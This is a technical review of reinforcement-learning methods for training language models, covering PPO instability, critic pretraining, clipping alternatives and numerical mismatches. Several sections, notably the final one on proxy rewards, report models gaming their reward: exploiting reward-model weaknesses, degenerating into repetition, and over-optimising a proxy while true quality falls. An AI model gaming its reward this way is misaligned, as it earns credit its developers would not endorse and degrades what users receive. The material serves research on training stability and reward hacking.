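Training data often gives a model little need to use the image. *Safe RLHF-V* reports that Qwen2-VL-7B gave harmful answers to 4.0% of SPA-VL's requests without the images and 10.8% with them. For BeaverTails-V, the figures were 3.6% and 27.6%, which suggests that its images matter more. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rated the requests instead of the answers and found that adding the image changed the average safety rating by only about 0.2 on a five-point scale for both datasets. The images in BeaverTails-V may therefore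 make harmful answers more likely but seldom determine whether the request is dangerous.

Wu and colleagues built 10,115 pairs of requests with identical wording but different pictures, one safe and one unsafe. They edited images in both directions so that traces of editing would not reveal which picture was unsafe. PPO could use such pairs if its reward model received the image, since the same refusal would then score well with one picture and badly with the other. They instead used DPO with a second loss term that trains the model to prefer an answer when it accompanies the right picture. After this training, an average of 96.9% of Qwen2-VL-7B's responses to unsafe requests were harmless across eight tests, compared with 93.8% after DPO on SPA-VL's data.

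### Is PPO the default here?

PPO was the starting point for vision-language models in 2023, when Sun and colleagues adapted the method from text. By 2024, DPO was in use alongside it. Zhang and colleagues used both methods for their main results, but only DPO to study different question types, answer sources and other base models.

Safety papers from 2025 and 2026 used different methods. Bachu and colleagues used PPO, and *Safe RLHF-V* used constrained reinforcement learning derived from a PPO method. Li and colleagues chose a variant of DPO, citing earlier work that found DPO simpler, more efficient and more stable than traditional RLHF. Wu and colleagues also built on DPO. *VisuoAlign* (Li, Zhao and Liu, 2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples of safe reasoning found by tree search, without PPO or DPO.

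Of the five papers, two use reinforcement learning, two use DPO variants and one uses supervised fine-tuning. This shows that PPO is not the universal choice for vision-language safety, but five papers are far too few to show which method is most common. None of them trains its main model with GRPO, though the sample is also too small to show how often other researchers use it. Anyone counting more papers would have to check the actual loss in each, because a method's name may not match it. RLHF-V, a well-known project on reducing hallucinations, used a variant of DPO despite its name.

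## Why does PPO training collapse?

Some PPO runs fail while the reward is still climbing. *Manifold Percolation* (2025) describes a model that ended up repeating "Good good good" but scored higher than a model that still wrote coherent text. In other runs the reward drops. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO, and it suddenly began refusing to answer or breaking off mid-sentence. Its answers became shorter, the reward fell sharply and the run failed.

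When the reward rises but the answers get worse, the policy is usually exploiting a weakness in the reward model. *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) trained models on puzzles with PPO and no KL penalty. Performance improved throughout when the reward was based on the true answer, but with a reward model it improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below the starting level. A falling reward points to a fault in the training process, often in the critic, and can occur even when a program checks every answer.

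### Pattern collapse

Zheng and colleagues looked for metrics that could reveal a failing run without human ratings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model with ordinary PPO and compared its answers with the SFT model's during training. The losses settled smoothly and the reward rose, but the policy's win rate fell. They call this failure "pattern collapse" because the policy had adopted fixed ways of answering that the reward model scored too highly.

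At the same time, KL divergence from the SFT model and answer length rose sharply, while perplexity fell sharply. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token. A value of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens, so a fall means the model assigns higher probability to the tokens it generates. Answers can also get shorter in a collapse, as they did in Lin and colleagues' failed runs.

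Zheng and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Divide rewards by a running standard deviation | No clear benefit |
| Normalise rewards and clip extreme values | More stable, but KL divergence could still creep upwards |
| Normalise and clip advantages | Similar, but harder to tune |
| Change PPO's clipping range | Little effect |
| Add a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 | Stable over long runs |
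| Start the critic from the SFT model instead of the reward model | Similar results after early fluctuations |
| Train the critic alone before the policy | More stable |
| Start the policy from a model without SFT | Severe loss of language ability |

The KL penalty made the largest difference. Anthropic's researchers had doubted that they needed it, but they used a coefficient fifty times smaller. The result in the first row also differs from Engstrom and colleagues' finding that reward scaling mattered a great deal for robots. Most of these comparisons rest on training curves rather than human ratings, so they are better evidence about stability than about the quality of the final model.

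The researchers combined the most useful changes into a recipe called PPO-max:

- Normalise each batch of rewards using the mean and variance of past rewards, and clip the result.
- Add the KL penalty.
- Start the critic from the reward model and train it alone before the policy starts to learn.
- Clip the critic's loss and limit the size of each gradient.
- Keep only a small store of past answers.
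- Mix in pretraining text, as InstructGPT did.

PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. Human judges preferred the English PPO-max model's answers on 62% of harmful prompts and the SFT model's on 5%, and rated the rest as ties. On ordinary requests, the figures were 44% and 30%. These tests show that the whole procedure improved on SFT, but they don't include a model trained with ordinary PPO.

### The scale of the reward

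A reward model learns only to rank answers to the same prompt, so its scores for different prompts may not be comparable. A good answer to one question might score 1 while a mediocre answer to another scores 100. When the scores vary widely, so do the advantages, and therefore the size of the updates.

PPO-max deals with this by normalising the rewards. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, tried that method on their own models, but training often diverged suddenly. They got much better results by normalising the advantages within each batch.

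Normalising advantages has a drawback late in training. If two answers have advantages of 0.01 and −0.01, normalising turns them into 1 and −1, the same values it would give if the advantages had been 1 and −1 to begin with. Once the policy has stopped improving, the remaining differences are mostly noise, but the updates stay as large as before. Kutalev and Markoff saw their models slowly deteriorate at this stage and recommend stopping early or lowering the learning rate.

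### A jump in the critic's loss

In the logs of their failed runs, Lin and colleagues found that the critic's loss had risen sharply before the collapse or at the same time. A sharp rise is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the critic caused the collapse. If the policy suddenly starts writing broken answers, the rewards change and even a good critic will mispredict them.

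Raising the critic's learning rate, lowering it, and changing it every ten batches did not help much. Training then restarted from the model three iterations before the collapse, with a fresh critic that was trained alone for the first iteration. The policy reached a much higher reward this time, but training still tended to collapse again within 10 to 20 iterations. Because the restart also undid the latest policy updates, the gain can't be credited to the new critic alone.

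Training was also unstable with batches of 128 or 2,048 answers, so the researchers used 512. Between 0.05 and 0.3, a smaller KL coefficient led to a higher final reward, as the theory predicts. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. This pattern held across more than 20 runs.

### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied ordinary PPO to a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. A program scored each answer 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy on AIME problems fell. The program did not score length, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

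They found that earlier tokens tended to have higher advantages. The critic was initialised from a reward model, so it scored unfinished answers too low, as in Huang and colleagues' example. Its predictions therefore rose as an answer went on, even when the chance of success had not changed, and PPO treated each rise as a sign that the latest token had helped.

A hypothetical example shows how this can shorten answers. Suppose a full 1,000-token solution is right half the time, so its average reward is 0. The critic's prediction rises steadily from −1 at the start to 0 at the end. After 100 tokens, when the prediction is −0.9, the policy can keep reasoning or stop and guess. A guess is right only 20% of the time.

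| Choice after 100 tokens | Average reward | Average advantage, λ = 0.95 | Average advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning | 0 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Stop and guess | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With λ = 0.95, PPO favours guessing even though guessing gets a lower reward than solving the problem in full. The guess gets its reward immediately, and that reward, −0.6, is higher than the −0.9 the critic predicted. The reward for the full solution arrives 900 tokens later, so it adds almost nothing to the advantage of starting that solution. With λ = 1, the later reward counts in full and the full solution gets the higher advantage, although the advantage estimates are noisier.

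The same loss of signal slows the critic's own learning. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VAPO* that 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006. So with λ = 0.95, if the critic predicts 0 everywhere and the final reward is 1, its target 100 tokens before the reward is only 0.006. With λ = 1, the target is 1 at every token.

### Repairing the critic

Yuan and colleagues proposed value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), which changes PPO in two ways. They first trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy until its predictions settled, using the actual final reward as the target. During PPO, they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages.

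After the critic was pretrained, answers no longer collapsed in length. With a context limit of 8,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME was 5.6% for ordinary PPO, 29.4% with critic pretraining but no separate λ, and 41.9% with both changes (VC-PPO). With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8%.

The policy's λ also affected accuracy. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, accuracy was 34.3% for a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3% for 0.95, 41.9% for 0.99 and 29.4% for 1. The policy therefore benefited from the noise reduction of a λ below 1, even though the critic learned best from the full reward.

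Yuan and colleagues argue that using a critic trained with a different λ from the policy's adds no bias to the policy gradient. This is true when the critic's prediction is only subtracted as a baseline. But when the policy's λ is below 1, the advantages also include the critic's predictions for later tokens, and errors in those predictions can still bias the gradient. So the critic still needs pretraining, even with a separate λ.

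VAPO keeps both changes and makes the policy's λ depend on the answer's length l:

λ = 1 − 1 / (αl)

With the paper's setting of α = 0.05, λ is 0.8 for a 100-token answer, 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. In a 10,000-token answer, the final reward keeps about 82% of its weight 100 tokens from the end, compared with 0.6% at λ = 0.95. But its direct weight at the first token of a long answer is only about e^(−1/α), or two billionths. Each token's advantage directly reflects rewards over roughly the next 5% of the answer and relies on the critic's estimates for rewards beyond that.

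The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model with seven changes to PPO and then removed them one at a time. The scores are average accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ values | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
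| VAPO without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| VAPO without extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| VAPO without several answers per prompt | 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

Removing each of the three changes to the critic and λ caused one of the four largest drops. The seven drops add up to 123 points, but full VAPO scores only 55 points above ordinary PPO, so the changes depend on one another. Three runs of full VAPO all peaked at 60 or 61%, and none crashed.

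### Do these explanations hold elsewhere?

Yuan and Yue worked on both VC-PPO and VAPO, so results from other groups are important. Zheng and colleagues had found that the critic's starting weights hardly affected the outcome, which seems to contradict VC-PPO. The difference is probably due to answer length, because a chatbot's answers are usually much shorter than long chains of reasoning. In a shorter answer, the reward passes back through fewer tokens and the critic can correct its early errors sooner. Zheng and colleagues also used a KL penalty, while Yuan and colleagues set theirs to zero. Both groups found that training the critic in advance helped.

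*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports stable runs with models of up to 397 billion parameters, using critic pretraining, separate λ values and a length-dependent λ. It sets α to 1.5, thirty times VAPO's value, which gives the final reward about half its full weight even at the first token. It doesn't test training without these λ settings, so the results show that the remedies work at large scale but not that they are all necessary.

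A critic pretrained only on the initial policy's answers could learn that a long answer is almost certainly wrong. In one study, just 5.0% of the initial policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% later in training. Pretraining the critic on answers from policies of different strengths gave better early predictions and a better final policy, although the two training sets also differed in size.

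In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that the known remedies are incomplete. They trained 9-billion-parameter models on programming, mathematics and web-search tasks, and trained the critic for 30 steps before updating the policy. Ordinary PPO and VAPO (without its extra imitation loss) each collapsed on at least one task. Ordinary PPO used λ = 1, so a fading reward signal can't explain its collapse. The policy also took only one step per batch, which rules out answers generated by an earlier version of the policy as the cause.

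The researchers traced part of the problem to answers that hit the length limit. Developers sometimes exclude these answers from training because the rewards for them are unreliable. If only one answer in ten finishes, and finished answers score 0.9 on average while unfinished ones score 0, the true average is 0.09, but a critic trained only on finished answers learns to predict 0.9. If the policy ignores the unfinished answers too, nothing directly discourages it from exceeding the limit. In a programming run with this set-up, the reward for finished answers rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. Training the critic on all answers and the policy only on finished ones worked better.

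Training also suffered because rewards were noisier for some prompts than for others. If one prompt always earns a reward of 0.5 and another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the correct prediction for both is 0.5. A critic that has learned this gets no gradient from the first prompt but keeps getting large, random gradients from the second. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave noisy prompts less weight in the critic's loss. In the programming task, removing this weighting led to a lasting collapse when the critic trained on four small minibatches per batch, but only a temporary drop when it trained on a single large one.

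Most of the comparisons used one run per method and task. Only the programming test used more, with three runs each for the full method and the strongest alternative. The alternative collapsed in two of the three runs and the full method in none, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a recipe is stable.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) disputes the focus on the critic. It attributes the instability in long reasoning to how the policy is updated, and reports that the instability lessens when updates are small and have little noise. The two views are partly compatible, since a bad critic is one source of noisy updates. The critic may also miss important changes within an answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that the critic's predictions stayed fairly flat while the real chance of success changed sharply.

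Training can also collapse without a critic. Shen and colleagues saw two critic-free methods improve and then decline when each prompt had only one answer, and *CPGD* (2025) reports collapses in critic-free runs despite clipping. Some failures have simpler causes, such as low numerical precision, which *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) fixed by using 32-bit numbers throughout PPO. Near a log-probability of −10, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can only represent values 0.0625 apart, so the smallest change it can represent in a probability ratio is about 6%. In *LMRL Gym* (2023), PPO improved briefly and then collapsed, mainly on a maze task, and the researchers could not identify the cause.

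## Does clipping keep the updates small?

PPO's clipped loss uses the probability of only the token that the old policy sampled. The probabilities of the other tokens in the vocabulary can change a great deal while that one stays the same.

Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and samples the first. A few gradient steps later, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. The sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. Yet the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is 0.91, whereas the limit on the average KL divergence in TRPO's robot experiments was 0.01.

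Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that with three or more possible actions, the KL divergence has no upper bound even if the sampled action's ratio stays within the clipping range, because the probability of some other action can fall to zero.

The ratio can also leave the range, since gradients from other samples and the optimiser's momentum can push a clipped token further out. Wang and colleagues proved that a small step pushes the ratio further out whenever the gradient of the whole batch points in the direction the clipped sample has already moved. This was true for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. On almost all their tasks, ratios exceeded 4, although the upper limit was 1.2. Their method, Truly PPO, uses KL divergence to decide when to act, and reverses the gradient instead of removing it.

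Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, object that the proof about KL divergence covers an extreme case with a single data point. Over many samples, ratios do measure how far the policy has moved. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, or the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. It equals

½ × average of |ρ − 1|

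over samples from the old policy. In the three-token example it is 0.199, and one sample in five would have been the third token, with a ratio of 0.005. A batch average can therefore reveal a large change. But PPO decides token by token, and a batch rarely contains the same text twice after the first few words, so each decision rests on one sample from a very large vocabulary.

### Rare tokens and common tokens

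Even for the sampled token, the ratio is a poor guide to how much probability has moved:

| Change in probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Does PPO clip it at ε = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10 | 0.00009 | Yes, if the advantage is positive |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | No |

The first change barely alters the model's output. The second raises the share of answers that continue differently at that point from one in a hundred to one in five. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses similar examples to argue that ratio clipping is unsuitable for large vocabularies.

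Unlikely tokens come up often in training. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of those sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. At that rate, a 300-token answer would contain about 23 of them.

Clipping slows the rise of rare tokens. A good token that starts at a probability of 0.01 loses its gradient once it passes 0.012, while one that starts at 0.8 can reach 0.96. Even if every batch took the rare token to its limit, it would need 22 batches to reach 0.5. Qi and colleagues found that the tokens PPO-style clipping affected most often in maths training included numbers and symbols, but also "Wait", "Next" and "Since", which can begin a new step of reasoning.

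*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, which keeps PPO's clipped loss. Tokens with a probability below 0.2 that hit the upper limit accounted for about 20% of all clipping. Their share rose as high as 60% in the first 50 steps, and entropy collapsed over the same period.

### Raising the upper limit

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 to preserve entropy, and keeps the lower limit at 0.8. Rewarding an unlikely token usually spreads out the policy's probabilities, but the upper limit cuts these updates short. Li and colleagues cite earlier work which found that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it. When both limits are equally far from 1, the upper limit has the stronger effect, so entropy falls even when the rewards are random.

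The higher limit lets the probability of a rare token rise only slightly further. A token with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. A token with probability 0.8 no longer has an effective upper limit, because 1.28 × 0.8 is more than 1.

In the *BandPO* experiments, the higher limit prevented the early entropy collapse and improved average accuracy for three of four models. In other experiments, it raised entropy too much. In *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw entropy grow uncontrollably when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DAPO. Qi and colleagues report excessively high entropy in all five of their large experiments with the higher limit.

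Qi and colleagues also tested which limit holds learning back. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and removed one or both limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1:

- Without the upper limit, entropy stayed high but learning was not much faster.
- Without the lower limit, learning was much faster at first, but entropy then collapsed and performance fell.
- Without either limit, learning was both fast and stable.

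DAPO's diagnosis therefore seems to be only half right. Rare tokens in bad answers also need room to become less probable.

### Limiting the probability that moves

Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), the method that Qi and colleagues propose, keeps PPO's habit of removing gradients but changes the test. In its simplest version, a token loses its gradient if the next step would move it further from the old policy and

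|π(a_t | s_t) − π_old(a_t | s_t)| > δ

with δ = 0.15 or 0.2. The rare token in the table above has moved by only 0.00009, so it keeps its gradient. The common one has moved by 0.19, so it loses its gradient at δ = 0.15 but narrowly keeps it at 0.2. Another version applies a limit of 0.05 to the KL divergence between two-way distributions, the sampled token against everything else.

For each token, BandPO clips the ratio ρ at the highest and lowest values that any distribution within a chosen divergence δ of the old policy could give. If p is the token's old probability and the divergence is total variation, the limits are 1 ± δ/p. This is equivalent to DPPO's simplest rule, since multiplying |ρ − 1| ≤ δ/p by p limits the change in the token's probability to δ. The two methods also have the same boundary when both use the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one.

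Riemannian isometric policy optimisation (RIPO), from Cai and colleagues, uses an approximation to the KL divergence and allows

|ρ − 1| ≤ √(δ/p)

The formulas give these points at which a token loses its gradient:

| Rule | Rising from 0.01 | Rising from 0.8 | Falling from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| DAPO, upper limit 1.28 | 0.013 | no limit | 0.79 |
| DPPO, probability moved, δ = 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
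| DPPO or BandPO, KL divergence, δ = 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.905 | 0.92 |
| RIPO, δ = 0.05 | 0.032 | no limit | 0.77 |

The KL rule is much looser than PPO for rare tokens and tighter for common ones. RIPO's derivation implies the same pattern, but at the default δ = 0.05 RIPO is looser than PPO for every token, because its limit of √(0.05/p) is never below 0.22, while PPO's is 0.2. Some of RIPO's advantage could therefore come from looser limits in general. However, RIPO still scored about 41% on AIME 2024, compared with 31.7% for GRPO, when δ was 0.02, which is stricter than PPO for tokens with probability above 0.5.

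### How well do the new limits work?

Li and colleagues compared BandPO with GRPO under both kinds of clipping, running each experiment three times. These are average accuracies in per cent on three maths competitions, with 32 attempts per problem:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with higher upper limit | BandPO, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
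| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

With the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO clipped about as many tokens overall as GRPO but almost no rare ones, and entropy settled at about 0.2 instead of 0.02. The average fell for all four models when BandPO's limits on common tokens were loosened to match DAPO's, so the tighter limits seem to help too.

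BandPO has to solve an equation numerically for each token when it uses KL divergence. The BandPO paper suggests storing the solutions in a lookup table. Because BandPO's boundary is the same as DPPO's, an implementation could also skip the equation by comparing the divergence with δ directly.

DPPO's simplest version adds almost no computation, because it needs only the two probabilities that PPO already uses. But in the three-token example at the start of this section, the sampled token's probability doesn't change, so this version, like PPO, would not limit the update. A fuller version would detect the change because it also tracks the old policy's 20 most likely tokens. The two versions performed about equally well in training, which suggests that such cases are uncommon or do little harm.

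Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 maths problems. In all five set-ups, DPPO learned faster and reached better final scores than GRPO with the higher upper limit. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of chatbot answers. By step 150, its length-corrected win rate had risen from 59.4% before training to 77.1% with GRPO and 80.9% with DPPO. Later versions had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, so a better limit on each update did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

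Nearly all these experiments use GRPO's group average instead of a critic. The exception is a test in which Cai and colleagues put RIPO's limits into ordinary PPO and trained four models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Parameters | PPO | PPO with DAPO's limits | PPO with RIPO's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 58.0% | 58.7% | 61.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.2% | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 7 billion | 91.7% | 90.8% | 93.5% |
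| 14 billion | 93.2% | 93.6% | 94.4% |

The results point in a consistent direction, but the test has about 1,000 problems and each model tried each one once, so chance alone could shift a score by about a point. The evidence for changing the clipping limits in PPO with a critic is therefore promising but weak.

### A penalty in place of clipping

Clipping has another weakness: once a token is outside the range, nothing in its own loss pulls it back. Xie and colleagues replaced the clipped loss with

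ρA − |A| (ρ − 1)² / (2ε)

For a positive advantage, this is highest at ρ = 1 + ε, PPO's upper limit. Its slope with respect to ρ is A × [1 − (ρ − 1)/ε]. With A = 1 and ε = 0.2, the slope falls from 1 at ρ = 1 to 0.5 at 1.1, zero at 1.2 and −0.5 at 1.3, where the negative slope pushes the ratio back down. PPO's slope stays at 1 until the ratio reaches 1.2 and is zero above that.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, applied this loss to language models under the name CFPO. It takes one changed line of code and no new settings. They compared it with clipping in RLHF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, without a critic in either case:

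| Measure | SFT | Clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult user requests | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general tests | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

CFPO reduced the SFT model's general ability by about 4%, compared with 12% for clipping, and did not gain reward by making answers longer. It also learned more slowly. In maths training it roughly matched GRPO on harder problems, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models did worse on GSM8K, partly because they left answers incomplete or switched language.

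This penalty still depends on the ratio, which can be extreme for rare tokens. For the token that went from 0.00001 to 0.0001, the bracket in the slope is 1 − 9/0.2 = −44, so a negligible change in probability produces a correction 44 times as strong as the original push. In DRPO, Yao and colleagues fix this by multiplying the penalty by the token's old probability and replacing ε with δ. The bracket then becomes 1 − |π − π_old|/δ for a token moving away from the old policy. With δ = 0.15, it is almost exactly 1 for the rare token and −0.27 for a token that has fallen from 0.99 to 0.80.

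Across six training set-ups, DRPO matched or beat the best of the other methods, including DPPO. Several researchers worked on both methods, so independent tests would be useful. Using the paper's threshold of 12.5 as δ in this formula would leave the penalty with almost no effect, because a probability cannot move by more than 1. The number probably refers to a differently scaled coefficient.

Training with no limit sometimes worked well in these tests, and occasionally better than a limit based on ratios. But in three of the six set-ups the gains did not last. In one, accuracy fell from 25% to 17%.

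### Two engines, two sets of probabilities

Large training systems usually have two sets of probabilities for the old policy, because one piece of software generates the answers quickly and another computes the gradients. Both use the same weights, but they round numbers and order their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

These small differences affect the ratios of rare tokens most. If the generation engine gives a token a probability of 0.0010 and the training engine gives it 0.0013, the ratio is 1.3 before any training. If the probabilities are 0.900 and 0.903, the absolute difference is ten times as large but the ratio is only 1.003. In a 30-billion-parameter model with identical weights in both engines, Qi and colleagues found that ratios for unlikely tokens varied widely while the probability differences stayed small.

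Many training libraries run the finished answers through the training engine and use its probabilities as the old policy. Every ratio then starts at 1, which hides the mismatch without removing it. To test the effect, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should eventually solve nearly all of them. Training with a clipped loss and recomputed probabilities collapsed. DPPO succeeded with the generation engine's recorded probabilities but collapsed with recomputed ones. Using the recorded probabilities also saves a pass over the data, which the researchers estimate reduces training computation by about 25%.

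In one experiment, training with no limit on the updates collapsed even at very small learning rates. The damage came from at most 0.5% of updates, where the probability of a token in a bad answer had already fallen by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilised training. A fall of more than 0.5 always gives a ratio below 0.5, so ordinary PPO clipping would also block them, provided it used the generation engine's probabilities. The experiment is therefore better evidence for calculating the ratio with those probabilities than for abandoning ratios.

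### Answers from older policies

Asynchronous systems generate answers and train at the same time, so an answer can be several updates old when it is used. This adds a further gap between the model that generated the answer and the model being trained. If a token's probability rises by 5% at each update, its ratio passes 1.2 after four updates, so the token can already be outside the clipping range when training on that answer begins.

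Çağatan and colleagues tested the effect of reusing the same answers many times. GRPO became unstable at around eight passes over each batch, and most runs collapsed by 16. CFPO remained stable for longer, though two of three base models still broke down at 16. Splitting fresh answers into as many as eight minibatches did not cause collapse by itself, but it could when combined with four passes. The effects of old data and repeated steps seem to add up, so a system that tolerates one may fail with both.

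### Correcting the mismatch

Importance weights can correct for both gaps because they compare the current policy with the distribution the text was sampled from. But a few very large weights can dominate a batch. Truncation caps each weight at a maximum C, while masking discards tokens or whole answers with extreme weights.

The evidence for truncation is mixed. In the 1,460-problem test, Qi and colleagues found that two methods with a cap of 3 collapsed earlier than the same methods without one. They suspect that the cap weakens the signal from rare tokens. But their larger experiments used a cap of 5 for every method, including DPPO, which trained stably, so a looser cap need not be harmful. They also cite earlier work in which truncation and masking often failed to combine speed with stability. Masking by lost probability worked better in their own test, preventing collapse when it blocked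 falls of more than 0.5 but not when it blocked only falls of more than 0.8.

Higher precision reduces the mismatch at its source. Float16 has as many bits as bfloat16 but uses more of them for precision. Near a log-probability of −10, this cuts the smallest possible change in the ratio from about 6% to about 0.8%. However, float16 covers a narrower range of numbers. Yao and colleagues tested the opposite change by moving a 30-billion-parameter model to 8-bit numbers, first for generation only and then for training as well. Runs using GRPO or the ratio-based penalty often collapsed early, while those using DRPO remained stable.

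That model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks it uses, and this changes the probabilities much more than the rounding alone would. Router replay records which sub-networks the generation engine used and makes the training engine use the same ones. In Qi and colleagues' tests, DPPO without router replay outperformed GRPO with it, and adding replay improved DPPO further.

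## What happens when the reward is only a proxy?

A PPO run can be stable and still make a model worse. When the critic, the clipping and the software work properly, the policy gets better at earning reward, including reward that comes from mistakes in the scoring. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for any behaviour that earns reward in a way the developers would not endorse. Over-optimisation is its measurable form, in which the reward keeps rising while a better measure of quality falls.

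In an extreme case, a sign error in Ziegler and colleagues' project reversed the reward, and PPO, working as designed, trained GPT-2 to write sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggest letting any labeller halt a run, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can.

### A stand-in for human judgement

Most reward errors are harder to see, and tracking them with human ratings throughout many runs would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million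 to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and ran PPO against the proxies, mostly without a KL penalty.

The proxy and gold scores both rose at first, but the gold score then peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. The same thing happened with best-of-n sampling. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small proxy ranked "A sponge" highest (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Out of 100, it ranked an answer about a tornado highest (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34).

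With 30,000 answers to choose from, the proxy picked one about a pothole. The gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, but not how far the larger one departs from what people want.

### The shape of the decline

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

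R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. (The paper calls them α and β, but b has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) The paper gives the constants only in plots, so the values here, a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, are illustrative. At a divergence of 9, d is 3 and the gold score is 3 × (0.6 − 0.2 × 1.10) ≈ 1.14. Other distances give:

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
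| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.14 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 (the peak) |
| 144 | 12 | 1.24 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

In general, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The policy loses all its gains when the divergence reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

Larger proxies had a lower b, while a stayed about the same. In the example, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.18 would move the peak from a divergence of 55 to 106 and raise its height from 1.48 to 1.86. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but their scores peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster.

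Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several on their data, and it cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They tested their formula for best-of-n sampling, d × (a − bd), more strictly by fitting it to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

More preference data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

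√min(log M, K)

Loosening the KL limit therefore stops helping once K exceeds roughly log M. More data helps, but slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%.

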